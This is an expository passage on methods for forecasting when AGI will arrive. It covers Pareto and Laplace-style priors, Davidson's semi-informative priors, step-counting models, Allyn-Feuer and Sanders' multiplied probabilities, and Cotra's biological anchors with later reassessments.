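Benja Fallenstein, a research associate at MIRI, and Alex Mennen, a student at Berkeley, applied the Pareto model to AGI in *Predicting AGI* (2013). They estimated when researchers would have a clear path forward, rather than when people would build AGI. MIRI's *New Paper*, which announced the work, compares this to predicting when a plane will start taxiing to the runway, not when it will take off.

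They gave three justifications for the model. The first is dimensional analysis. If we know of no natural timescale for the problem, the only length of time we can use is the wait so far. The yearly chance of success must then be a unitless constant divided by that wait, which gives a Pareto distribution. The second is based on stable distributions, which keep their form when we add independent quantities. If a project has many steps and some could take enormously long, its total time can follow a stable distribution, and the probability of long waits then falls off as in a Pareto distribution. The third is Laplace's rule of succession, explained below.

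According to an AI-generated abstract of the paper, the model gives taxiing a 13% chance of starting within 30 years of 2013 and a 20% chance of starting 40 to 90 years after 2013. At least one of these figures is probably wrong, because they can't both come from one Pareto distribution. Under a Pareto distribution, the yearly chance that taxiing starts, if it hasn't already, always falls, so a 13% chance in the first 30 years allows at most about 17% for years 40 to 90. If the 13% is right and the count starts in 1956, when AI became a field, α is about a third and the median wait for a clear route is about four centuries.

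If there is a 13% chance of a clear route to AGI within 30 years, and people then need ten years to build it, there is a 13% chance of AGI within 40 years, not 30. AGI could also arrive without anyone ever having a clear idea of how much work was left. Researchers might keep improving a method without knowing when it will be good enough until it is.

Fallenstein and Mennen concluded that people should emphasize short-term strategies more under a Pareto distribution than under a less skewed distribution with the same median. For example, if a problem has gone unsolved for 60 years and the median time remaining is another 60 years, the Pareto model gives a 14% chance of a solution within the next ten years. A bell curve with the same median and a standard deviation of 20 years gives less than 1%.

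### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only the number of times it has risen before. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown probability of success, and assumed at the start that every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely. Under this model, the chance that the next trial succeeds after N failures and no successes is 1/(N + 2). This is the success rate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real trials.

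For AGI, we can count each year since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field began, as a trial. By 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance for the next year was 1 in 66. The chance of failing in all of the following sixteen years was

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81.

Nearly everything cancels, leaving a 65/81, or 80%, chance of no AGI by the end of 2036, so the chance of AGI by then was 20%. In general, the chance of success within s more years is s/(N + 1 + s), which is the Lindy–Gott rule with one extra year of failure.

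The yearly chance of solving a problem falls the longer it stays open, even though the problem isn't getting harder, because each failure makes it more likely that the problem was hard all along. Suppose half of all problems are easy, with a 10% chance of being solved each year, and half are hard, with a 1% chance. A new problem of unknown difficulty then has a 5.5% chance of being solved in the first year. If it's still open after twenty years, there is an 87% chance that it's hard, and the chance of solving it in the next year is only 2.2%.

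Laplace's rule gives absurd results for the early years. It implies that the researchers at Dartmouth had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. If we count months as trials instead of years, the chance within ten years rises to 99%. After many failures, the choice of trial length stops mattering, and by 2020 both versions give a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But if the starting assumption was far too optimistic, the forecast for 2036 is probably too optimistic as well.

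### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In March 2021, Open Philanthropy published Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, which Karnofsky used as a check on his own forecast. Davidson asked what someone should believe if all they had learned since going into isolation in 1956 was how much effort people were putting into AI each year and that nobody had built AGI. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

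Davidson replaced Laplace's 50% with a first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year of serious work. If this is 1/N, the yearly chance after n failures is 1/(N + n), and the chance of success within s more years is

s / (N − 1 + n + s).

With his preferred value of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%. The Lindy–Gott rule would give the same answer for a field that had failed for 363 years, so choosing 1/300 is equivalent to adding 299 years of failure to the actual 64.

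The 64 real years of failure reduced the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, so the forecast is low almost entirely because of the starting value. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far isn't strong evidence against AGI by 2036. To put the chance of AGI by then much below 5%, someone would need either to have expected, before anyone tried, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years, or to have evidence that the model leaves out.

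How fast failures lower the yearly chance depends on another input, the number of imaginary successes. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100. Fifty failures then lower the yearly chance to 1/600 with a tenth of an imaginary success, 1/150 with one, and 1/105 with ten. Davidson found the extreme values unreasonable and used one imaginary success for most of his estimates.

Davidson used four reference classes to choose the first-trial probability.

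| Past or present cases | First-trial probability they suggest | How informative Davidson thought them |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field tried to build | Above 1/3,000, with a conservative estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50 | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly |
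| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the ambitious technologies, he listed eleven successes that took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out failures, so his conservative estimate allows only a 25% chance of success within a hundred years, which gives 1/300. The mathematical conjectures had the best data, but he doubted that proving one is much like building AGI. He called all four arguments fairly weak.

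Reviewers suggested other classes, such as ancient ambitions like immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. People have achieved only the moon flight, so this class would suggest a much lower probability. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent debates about the future of AI are best understood as subjective disagreements about the history and future of technological change. The choice of reference class is a clear example, since two people can agree about every existing machine and still choose different past cases.

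Davidson's final estimates of the chance of AGI are 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35%. These estimates also allow for other ways of counting trials and for the possibility that AGI is impossible. In Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), the chance reaches 10% around 2044, even though the median date is after 2100.

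### When to start counting, and what to count

All these models need a date when people began trying to solve the problem. Davidson considered 1945, when the first digital computer appeared, and 2000, when computing power roughly equal to a human brain's first became affordable. He also considered 1650, when philosophers started trying to represent thought with symbols, and 5000 BC, because people have always tried to automate their work. The table shows how the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020, depends on this choice.

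| Start of the count | Lindy–Gott rule | Davidson's model with a first-trial probability of 1/300 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 44% | 4.8% |
| 1956 | 20% | 4.2% |
| 1945 | 18% | 4.1% |
| 1650 | 4% | 2.3% |
| 5000 BC | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The Lindy–Gott rule is almost useless when people disagree about the start date. Davidson's model depends less on that date because it adds 299 imaginary years of failure, which outnumber the real ones unless the count starts before about 1720. But a year in ancient Egypt shouldn't count as much as a year since 1956. When Davidson weighted years by how much technological progress people made in them, the seven thousand years before 1956 counted as only 139 modern years, and the chance of success by 2036 rose from 0.2% to 3.1%.

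Weighting years in this way is a step towards counting effort instead of time, which can change the forecast greatly. If we apply the Pareto model with α = 1 to calendar years since 1956, the chance in 2026 of AGI within ten years is 12.5%. If we apply it to total research effort instead, and that total grows by 11% a year, it doubles about every 6.6 years and each doubling has a 50% chance of producing AGI. The chance within ten years is then 65%, so the same value of α can't be right for both time and effort.

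The Pareto model also gives a constant yearly chance of a solution when total effort grows by a fixed percentage each year, because the extra effort exactly offsets the growing evidence that the problem is hard. This could be one reason why the record of mathematical conjectures fits a constant yearly chance, if total mathematical research grew this way while they were open.

Davidson tried to avoid this trap by asking whether AI research was growing unusually fast. He counted each 1% increase in total researcher-years as a trial and chose the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research, would get the same forecast as before. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year, so AI got more than twice as many trials a year as a typical field. This raised the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

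He also tried counting each 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone had used to develop an AI system. This raised the estimate to 15%, mainly because he expected computing to get much cheaper and spending to grow.

Like Cotton-Barratt's model, one version of that estimate gave equal weight to each tenfold increase in computation, here between two bounds taken from biology. The lower bound was the computation needed to run a human brain for two weeks, about 10²¹ operations. The upper bound was a rough estimate of all the computation in animal nervous systems during evolution, about 10⁴¹. Davidson kept 20% for the possibility that AGI needs even more, which left 4% for each of the twenty tenfold steps. The resulting chance of AGI by 2036 was 15% if the largest training run cost 100 million dollars by then and 29% if it cost 100 billion.

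### What has happened since 2021

Davidson's report is now a historical estimate. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has added a note to the report that some of its content may be outdated.

Davidson's conservative assumption, that spending on the largest training runs would reach 100 million dollars by 2036, quickly went out of date. Davidson had pointed out that this spending had recently grown more than tenfold every two years, and in 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that training GPT-4 had cost more than 100 million dollars. If we drop the conservative assumption and keep only the one of 100 billion dollars, Davidson's average estimate from computation rises from 15% to 20%.

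The estimate from the calendar-year version has hardly changed. If nobody has built AGI on Davidson's definition by the end of 2026, the model will include six more failures, and the yearly chance will fall from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. During those six years, language models went from GPT-3 to solving open problems posed by Paul Erdős, but this progress doesn't affect the estimate because the model updates only on whether people have built AGI.

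Davidson listed as a weakness that the model counts only failures and ignores how capable current AI systems are. In 2021 he thought this made the near-term forecasts too high, because the best systems were not nearly as capable as AGI. By 2026 the same omission could make them too low. That depends on whether recent progress leads towards AGI, which a count of failures doesn't show.

These models also treat a goal as a single event, although AGI might require several separate breakthroughs. When Davidson required a hundred of them and kept the chance of success in the first hundred years the same, the chance by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 6.9%. People were very unlikely to achieve all hundred in the first few decades, so more of the fixed chance falls in later decades. The model doesn't assume that a particular number of breakthroughs was still missing in 2020, so someone who knew that many were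 missing would have a reason to lower the forecast.

### If the problem may be impossible

The Pareto model and Laplace's rule both imply that people will eventually solve the problem if they keep trying. Some problems have no solution, so a forecaster should assign some probability to the problem being impossible and raise it as attempts fail.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that a problem is solvable and that, if it is, the solution is equally likely to come in any of the roughly 20 doublings of effort between 1 and 1,000,000 units. People spend 1,000 units, which covers about 10 of those doublings, and fail. Failure by this point had a 50% chance if the problem is solvable and was certain if it isn't, so the probability that it is solvable falls from 80% to 67%. The chance that the next doubling solves it is then 6.7%, compared with 10% if the problem were known to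 be solvable.

A commenter on Cotton-Barratt's post imagined an engineer who sees a prize for a bridge design with harsh constraints. The engineer thinks there is a 25% chance that any design can meet them, and would lower this to less than 10% after working for a certain time without success. These estimates are consistent only if the engineer has at least a two-thirds chance of finding a design in that time when one exists. An engineer who would probably miss a possible design in that time should lower the estimate by less.

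Davidson assigned a 20% initial probability to AGI being impossible. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, 64 years of failure raise that 20% only to 23%, and allowing for impossibility lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.2%. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, the same 64 years raise the probability of impossibility to 67%, and allowing for it lowers the chance by 2036 from 18% to 5.9%, which is less than the 7.9% for a first-trial probability of 1/50. So people who start out certain that a problem will be easy if it is possible should, after a long run of failures, become the most doubtful that it is possible.

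### A bad approach or a hard problem

So far a failure has counted as evidence about the problem, but it might only mean that people tried a bad approach. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026), Nicholas Wu, an economist at Microsoft Research, studies how someone should act when they can't tell which it is. In the model, a solver can think of a new approach at a fixed cost, and each approach is either valid or flawed. Work on a flawed approach never succeeds, while work on a valid one succeeds at a random time, sooner on average if the problem is easy. The solver can't observe whether an approach is valid or whether the problem is easy. One of Wu's examples is AGI, where researchers may not know which design to use or at what scale it would work.

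If the solver knows how difficult the problem is, the best plan is to work on each approach for a fixed time and then drop it permanently. If the solver doesn't know the difficulty, they should sometimes go back to approaches they dropped.

A simplified example with yearly trials shows why. Suppose each approach has a 50% chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A year's work on a valid approach succeeds 90% of the time if the problem is easy and 10% of the time if it is hard. After a year of failure on approach A, the chance that A is valid falls from 50% to 33%. The solver then fails in a year's work on approach B. This second failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard, which could explain why A failed even if it is valid, so the chance that A is valid rises to 38%.

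After the work on B, a completely new approach's chance of success within a year drops from 20% to 15%, while the chance that another year on A succeeds drops only from 6.0% to 5.6%. If new approaches take a lot of effort to think of, going back to A can therefore become the better choice. In one example with Wu's own numbers, the solver works on the first approach for 1.06 units of time and then on the second for the same time. They then divide their effort between the two until time 2.25, before looking for a third.

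Wu also shows that if hard problems are slow to solve but not impossible, a solver who found the problem worth starting should never stop looking for new approaches. Long failure with the existing approaches then mostly shows that they are flawed. A flawed approach fails whether the problem is easy or hard, so its failure gives no information about the difficulty, and the solver's belief about the difficulty gradually returns to where it started. If hard problems are impossible, the solver eventually stops looking for new approaches and works only on the old ones.

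Wu's paper is about what a solver should do, but forecasters have the same difficulty interpreting failure. In the simplified example, the chance that the problem is hard starts at 50%. It rises to 64% after two years of failure on a single approach, but is back to 51% after thirty years. If people instead try thirty different approaches one after another, for a year each, and all fail, the problem is almost certainly hard. The Lindy–Gott rule and Laplace's rule give the same forecast in both cases, because they depend only on the number of years.

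## Missing steps, alternative routes and bounds on the difficulty

The number of years people have spent failing to solve a problem doesn't reflect what they know about the work that remains. Even if they don't know how to solve it, they may know that several steps have to happen one after another, which adds time, or that separate groups are trying different methods, which saves time. Such knowledge can give them a reason to think the solution is more likely to be far away than near, or the reverse.

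### Steps in sequence and routes in parallel

Suppose people need one more step to solve a problem. The step takes ten years on average, and they have the same chance of completing it in each year that it is still missing. The wait then follows an exponential curve, like the one that fitted the record of mathematical conjectures, and the chance of success within ten years is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The chance is more than half because a few very long waits raise the average.

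Suppose three such steps are missing and each takes a decade on average. If each has to wait for the one before, the average wait is 30 years and the chance of completing all three within ten years is 8%. If people could work on all three at once, the chance would be 63% cubed, or 25%. So a pessimist who lists three missing steps still has to show that nobody can start on one before finishing another.

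Now suppose five teams each work on a separate three-step route. Each team has a 92% chance of needing more than ten years, but the chance that all five need more is only 66%. That leaves a 34% chance that at least one team solves the problem within ten years. This improvement requires additional teams, though. If the people on a single route divide themselves among five, so that every step takes fifty years on average instead of ten, the chance of solving the problem within ten years drops from 8% to 0.6%.

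Routes can also share a step. If all five begin with the same step and then separate, the chance is 28% instead of 34%. A hundred such routes would raise it to 58%, but no number of routes can raise it above 63%, because the shared step alone takes more than ten years 37% of the time. Finding Szilard's missing element was such a step, because more reactor designs would have helped very little until somebody found it.

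### An unknown number of steps

People who don't know the route usually don't know how many steps are missing either. The table shows what happens if each step still takes ten years on average and the steps must be completed in order.

| Missing steps | Finished within 10 years | Unfinished after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1% |
| 2 | 26% | 4% |
| 3 | 8% | 12% |
| 4 | 2% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 44% |
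| Anything from 1 to 5, equally likely | 20% | 18% |

If a forecaster who was sure that three steps remained now thinks there could be anywhere from one to five, the average expected wait is still 30 years, and the median falls only from 27 years to 26. But early success and a very long wait both become more likely. The chance of success within ten years rises from 8% to 20%, and the chance of still waiting after fifty years rises from 12% to 18%.

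Most of the 20% comes from the possibility that only one step is missing. A forecaster who accepts the ten-year average has to be at least 92% sure that more than one step is missing to put the chance of success within ten years below 5%. An optimist who was sure that only one step was missing has to change their estimate much further in the other direction, from 63% to 20%.

The result also depends on the upper limit of the range. If the number of missing steps could be anything from one to twenty, the chance of success within ten years is only 5%, and the chance of still waiting after fifty years is 75%. Saying that you have no idea how many steps remain is therefore not enough to produce a forecast.

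### Plans that leave out steps

People who do have a plan are still prone to the planning fallacy. In a 1994 experiment, the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their final-year theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took about 56. Only around 30% finished by the date they had predicted. When asked how long they would take if everything went as badly as possible, they predicted 49 days on average, which was still about a week too short.

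Results like these are a reason to add time to any forecast based on a list of steps. A forecaster who counts three missing steps when there are four gives an 8% chance of success within ten years instead of 2%. But forecasters can also overlook routes. If five teams are working on different three-step routes and the forecaster knows about only one, the forecast is again 8%, when it should be 34%.

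The theses can't show which mistake is more common with unsolved problems. Each student was doing a kind of task that many others had finished, and nobody else could finish that student's thesis first.

### Multiplying ten probabilities

A more formal way to argue that AGI will come late is to list everything that has to go right and multiply the probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier events have happened. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, written for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between 10% and 45%. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders worked at OpenAI. They set a high bar, requiring that AI be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and that people have deployed it at scale.

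| Event by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than 25 dollars an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| They invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% |
| They massively expand production of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
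| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%, but not knowing how to build AGI is only a small part of why it is so low. They comment on the first row that "No one knows how to do it", but still give it 60% because progress was promising and effort was growing. The first two rows together give 24%, and the running cost lowers that to 3.8%. The remaining rows, mostly about manufacturing and politics, take it below 1%. A reader can accept every figure in the table and still think it fairly likely that by 2043 an AI could do most intellectual work at a high price.

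Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten probabilities of 79% multiply to about 10%, while ten of 93% multiply to about 50%. Small errors in the same direction therefore change the result greatly.

People are likely to make errors in the same direction if they forget to update on earlier successes as they go down the list. Suppose technology is equally likely to advance quickly, so that each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success, or slowly, so that each has a 30% chance. Before anything has happened, every step has a 60% chance. Multiplying ten of those gives 0.6%, but the true chance that all ten succeed is 17%. Each success makes the fast world more likely, so the estimate should rise to 75% for the second step, 84% for the third and 88% for the fourth. A forecaster who started at 60% may find it hard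 to give such high numbers to steps that look just as difficult.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had considered this and denied making the mistake. They assumed that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power stations far faster than the world of 2023 did, so they gave those rows higher probabilities. They also assumed that AGI would make war and regulation more likely, which lowered the probabilities in other rows. The disagreement is therefore about how large these adjustments should be.

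Another objection is that a surplus in one place can make up for a shortage in another. Suppose five independent quantities vary symmetrically around their averages. The chance that all five are above average is about 3%, but the chance that their total is above average is 50%. If only the total matters, requiring each one to be above average is far too pessimistic. The paper partly avoids this problem by combining software and hardware efficiency into a single figure of 16%. But the chance of expanding chip production enough also depends on that efficiency. The paper says that manufacturing would be easy if AGI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it needed a billion. If AGI already runs for less than $25 an hour, it probably doesn't need a billion, and it is hard to tell whether the paper's 46% for expanding production adequately reflects that.

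### Work that has to come first

Some items on that list also put a lower limit on how long the solution will take. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were almost certain that any transformative AGI by 2043 would run on transistors from expensive factories. Such factories, like fusion power stations, take years to build, and outsiders can see them being built.

Suppose construction takes four years and cannot begin until the last discovery has been made. The chance of success within ten years then falls from 63% to 45% if one discovery is missing, and from 8% to about 2% if three are.

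A minimum like this applies only to the goal it was worked out for. An AI would need millions of robots to do physical work everywhere, but not to do research on a computer. The minimum can also shrink without any new discoveries. Companies have built enormous data centres to train and run language models, and if a different method could use the same machines, its inventors wouldn't need to wait for new ones.

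### Slow methods that are sure to work

People can put an upper bound on a problem's difficulty whenever they have a method that is certain to work, even an inefficient one. For example, a thief who doesn't know the combination of a four-digit bicycle lock can try all 10,000 possibilities. At five seconds each, that takes just under 14 hours.

A bound of this kind rules out late dates without making early ones more likely. In the example with three missing steps, there is a 24% chance that the wait is longer than forty years. If people also have a method that is sure to finish in exactly forty years, that 24% moves to year forty, and the chance of success within ten years is still 8%. A bound that is too high doesn't change the forecast at all. For example, a computer could play perfect Go by searching every possible game, but the world doesn't have nearly enough computing power to do it.

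For AI, the usual candidate is evolution. It produced human intelligence by trial and error, without any understanding of how intelligence works, so people with enough computing power might be able to do the same. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a 169-page report that used this idea and several related ones to estimate how much computation training a transformative AI would take and when somebody would be able to afford it. Scott Alexander summarised her work in *Biological Anchors* (2022).

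Cotra measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ of these a second. Multiplying about 10¹⁵ synapses by one signal a second and one operation per signal gives a rough central figure of 10¹⁵. Cotra then made six estimates, which she called anchors, of the total FLOP needed for training.

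| What the estimate is based on | FLOP needed for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| What a brain computes during childhood and adolescence | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| The same, with tasks lasting hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| The same, with tasks lasting years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| The amount of information in the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
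| All the computation in animal brains during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The first figure comes from multiplying 10¹⁵ operations a second by about a billion seconds. The last comes from multiplying 10²⁰ animals alive at any one time by about 10⁵ operations a second each, over 10¹⁶ seconds. This calculation treats every animal as a nematode, a tiny worm, because nematodes are so numerous that other animals hardly affect the total.

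At 2020 prices, 10³³ operations would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected computing to get cheaper, algorithms to get more efficient and companies to spend more, until somebody was willing to pay the cost. Her combined forecast was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also compared AI with the brain, but they thought the brain did 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. Even the lower figure is a thousand times the top of Carlsmith's range, which is one reason they thought AGI was so unlikely to be cheap to run by 2043.

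### Does evolution really set an upper bound?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who thinks AGI probably needs more new ideas than many of his colleagues believe, broadly accepts that a big enough simulation of evolution would eventually work, but he doubts it would help soon. He expects the first people to try it would see almost nothing happen, because the simulated creatures wouldn't get far beyond what their designers had built in. The designers could simulate physics in more detail or search through many worlds, but both take far more computation. Shortcuts that save computation could also remove whatever made real evolution so productive. And generations have to follow one another, so a thousand times as many machines wouldn't necessarily finish the simulation a thousand times faster.

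The bound may also be too low because it comes from a single success, and people could only have made this calculation on a planet where evolution produced intelligence. If that happens on one planet in a thousand, a simulation would need about a thousand attempts on average, and the figure of 10⁴¹ would be a thousand times too low.

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imaginary conversations. It opens with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 expected strong AI in about 2010. Yudkowsky wouldn't accept Cotra's dates even as a loose upper bound. He argued that people who don't understand intelligence may waste more computation than biology did, and so need more than she estimated. If they come to understand it, they may find a method that uses computation so differently that her estimates can't be used to predict how much it needs.

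Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism didn't address how he used the report, which was to set bounds on when transformative AI might arrive. To do that, Cotra didn't need to know how people would build it. She only had to argue convincingly that they would be able to afford it by a certain date.

The reply works better for the middle anchors than for evolution. When Alexander entered several more pessimistic assumptions about spending and growth into Cotra's spreadsheet, along with faster algorithmic progress, the median date moved only from 2052 to about 2065. But under those assumptions, the evolution anchor implied that AI would probably not arrive this century. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the forecast mostly restated an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. A limit on a problem's difficulty puts a limit on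 the date of its solution only if people's resources keep growing until they are enough for a problem that hard.

Alexander also imagined a Victorian counterpart to Dreyfus's tree-climber, a scientist who notices that the moon travels through space and concludes that ships will do the same once they are as big as the moon. Alexander considered the answer that finding a method always means making something already possible more efficient, as when people stopped thinking of Go as a search through every game. If so, Cotra had already counted new methods as algorithmic progress. But he noted that the Victorian could equally well say that rockets are just a more efficient way to reach space than standing a long enough ship on its end and climbing it. The answer therefore depends on whether the inefficient method would actually work. It would for Go, but for AI that depends on the earlier question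 of whether people could rerun evolution.

### Cotra's forecast six years later

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander asked why the report's median now seemed about twenty years too late. He used an analysis by John Croxton, who had compared Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Effective computation combines the amount of computation with how efficiently algorithms use it. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson had expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown 10.7-fold a year.

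Cotra's forecasts were fairly close on spending and the price of computing. Most of the error came from algorithms, which she expected to get about 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency tripled each year. Her main evidence was a study of six image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because it was a harder and less well-defined target. Later research found that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where people haven't yet made the easy gains. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on the algorithms part of her forecast than on any other.

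A rough calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³ operations, and 10³³ is ten billion times as many. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would reach that number in 18 years, while growth of 10.7-fold a year would take under ten. Croxton put Epoch's figures into a later model of Davidson's, which included AI speeding up its own development, and got a forecast of 2030.

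If effective computation kept growing 10.7-fold a year, it would reach even the evolution anchor before 2040. But about half of that growth, in orders of magnitude, comes from using more computation. To reach the anchor, companies would need about five billion times as much computation as training GPT-3 took, and we can't assume that spending will grow for that long.

Croxton's comparison tests Cotra's inputs much better than her forecast date. Nobody had built AGI when Alexander wrote, so he was judging a forecast for the 2050s partly by newer forecasts, which could also be wrong. If the remaining work includes a step that more computation doesn't help with, we can infer little from the extra growth since 2020 about when people will finish.

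Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had pointed out that the model also left out some of the original uncertainty by using single values instead of ranges for important quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. This made the forecast too narrow and early dates too improbable. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander described another weakness, found by a reader named David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had estimated how far AI algorithms were behind the brain in 2020 by comparing other machines with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they could hardly show how good the algorithms of 2020 were.

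Yudkowsky expected AI before Cotra's median because he thought that if deep learning wasn't going to succeed until the 2050s, people would probably find some other method first. This reasoning fits the model of parallel routes. Suppose that in 2022 deep learning has a 50% chance of success by 2052, and that a separate method needs three steps that take ten years each on average. The chance that at least one of them succeeds by 2052 is then 79%, or 59% if the other method needs five steps. Alexander thought that Yudkowsky's reasoning had proved right because deep learning had advanced so quickly. But that progress doesn't show how long people would take to find another method if they needed one.

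## Whether transformative AI needs ideas nobody yet has

Many AI researchers think AGI will require another method besides large language models. People who make the unknown-direction objection now usually start from this view. They argue that large language models can never become AGI, so someone must first invent a new paradigm, and that AGI is far off because nobody knows what that paradigm will be.

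Some people argue that transformative AI is far away because language models aren't enough to reach it. Critics usually reply by defending language models, but Alexander (2026) argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that the argument fails even if its premise is true. The premise is only about what today's AI systems can become, while the date also depends on how quickly people find new ideas and turn them into working systems.

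### A survey of AI researchers

The evidence people most often cite for the premise is a survey of 475 people that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025, in a report by 24 experienced researchers. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. About 20% of the respondents were students, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research.

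The 76% is probably a share of fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. People with strong opinions about AGI may have been more likely to answer the questions about it.

The wording matters more. The survey question was about "scaling up current AI approaches", which TechSpot, in *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*, paraphrased more narrowly as adding computing power and data to current models. Neither version makes clear whether scaling up includes a change like the one OpenAI made in 2024 with o1, a language model trained to reason at length before it answers. A researcher who expected two more changes of that size to turn a language model into AGI could reasonably have answered "unlikely".

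So the survey is good evidence that many researchers doubted in early 2025 that scale alone would be enough. It is much weaker evidence that they thought language models were a dead end, and the question wasn't about when AGI would arrive. Some respondents might also answer differently now that language models have solved open problems in mathematics.

### What the critics think is missing

Yann LeCun thinks language models are a dead end. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he left Meta to build "world models" at his startup, AMI. These systems are meant to learn how the physical world behaves and predict what an action will do. According to IT之家's *AI 教父”杨立昆*, LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that the next breakthrough would come from such systems. He accepted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, but pointed out that a teenager learns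 to drive with a few hours of practice, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere.

He also compares how much data children and language models learn from. Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh* gives the figures. A large model might train on 20 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, at about three bytes each, for a total of 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain two megabytes a second, the child has taken in more than 100 terabytes.

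The comparison shows that text is only a small part of what people could train AI on. It doesn't show that a system needs visual data to become intelligent, since children born blind learn to reason without any. It also doesn't show how long a working world model will take to build.

Gary Marcus, another well-known critic, expects AGI to combine insights from deep learning with something else, according to Alexander. Many of the people AAAI surveyed would agree. Of those who answered the question, 62% thought human-level reasoning would require at least half of a system's techniques to be symbolic, meaning they work with explicit rules and logic.

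The AAAI report also lists weaknesses in current systems. The Decoder mentions long-term planning, continual learning, memory for particular events, causal reasoning and dealing with the physical world. An unsolved problem doesn't necessarily require an unknown idea, and people might solve some of these with more training or by combining existing methods. The report's chapter on embodied AI says that researchers may have "some (or most?)" of the building blocks for a robot with human-level abilities. Its chapter on reasoning treats the need for further breakthroughs as an open question.

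### Why others expect current methods to be enough

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen debated the premise in writing with Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). By Benson-Tilsen's account, Demski gave a 60% chance that people would build AGI by 2030. They used "AGI" to mean a system that could keep improving itself and do almost anything better than people can.

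Demski began by estimating that GPT-1 wrote at roughly elementary-school level in 2018 and that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had reached graduate-school level by 2024. He thought it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped around human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that these models learn mostly from human writing, so human level is where one might expect them to stop. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as he had stated it.

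Demski's better argument was that AI companies had already changed their methods twice to get past such limits. A model that only imitates text can do no better than the text people can supply. In 2022 companies began training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which raised the limit to what people can recognise as good. From 2024 they also trained models on problems whose answers a computer can check, so that a model could learn from its own successful attempts. He expected more changes like these.

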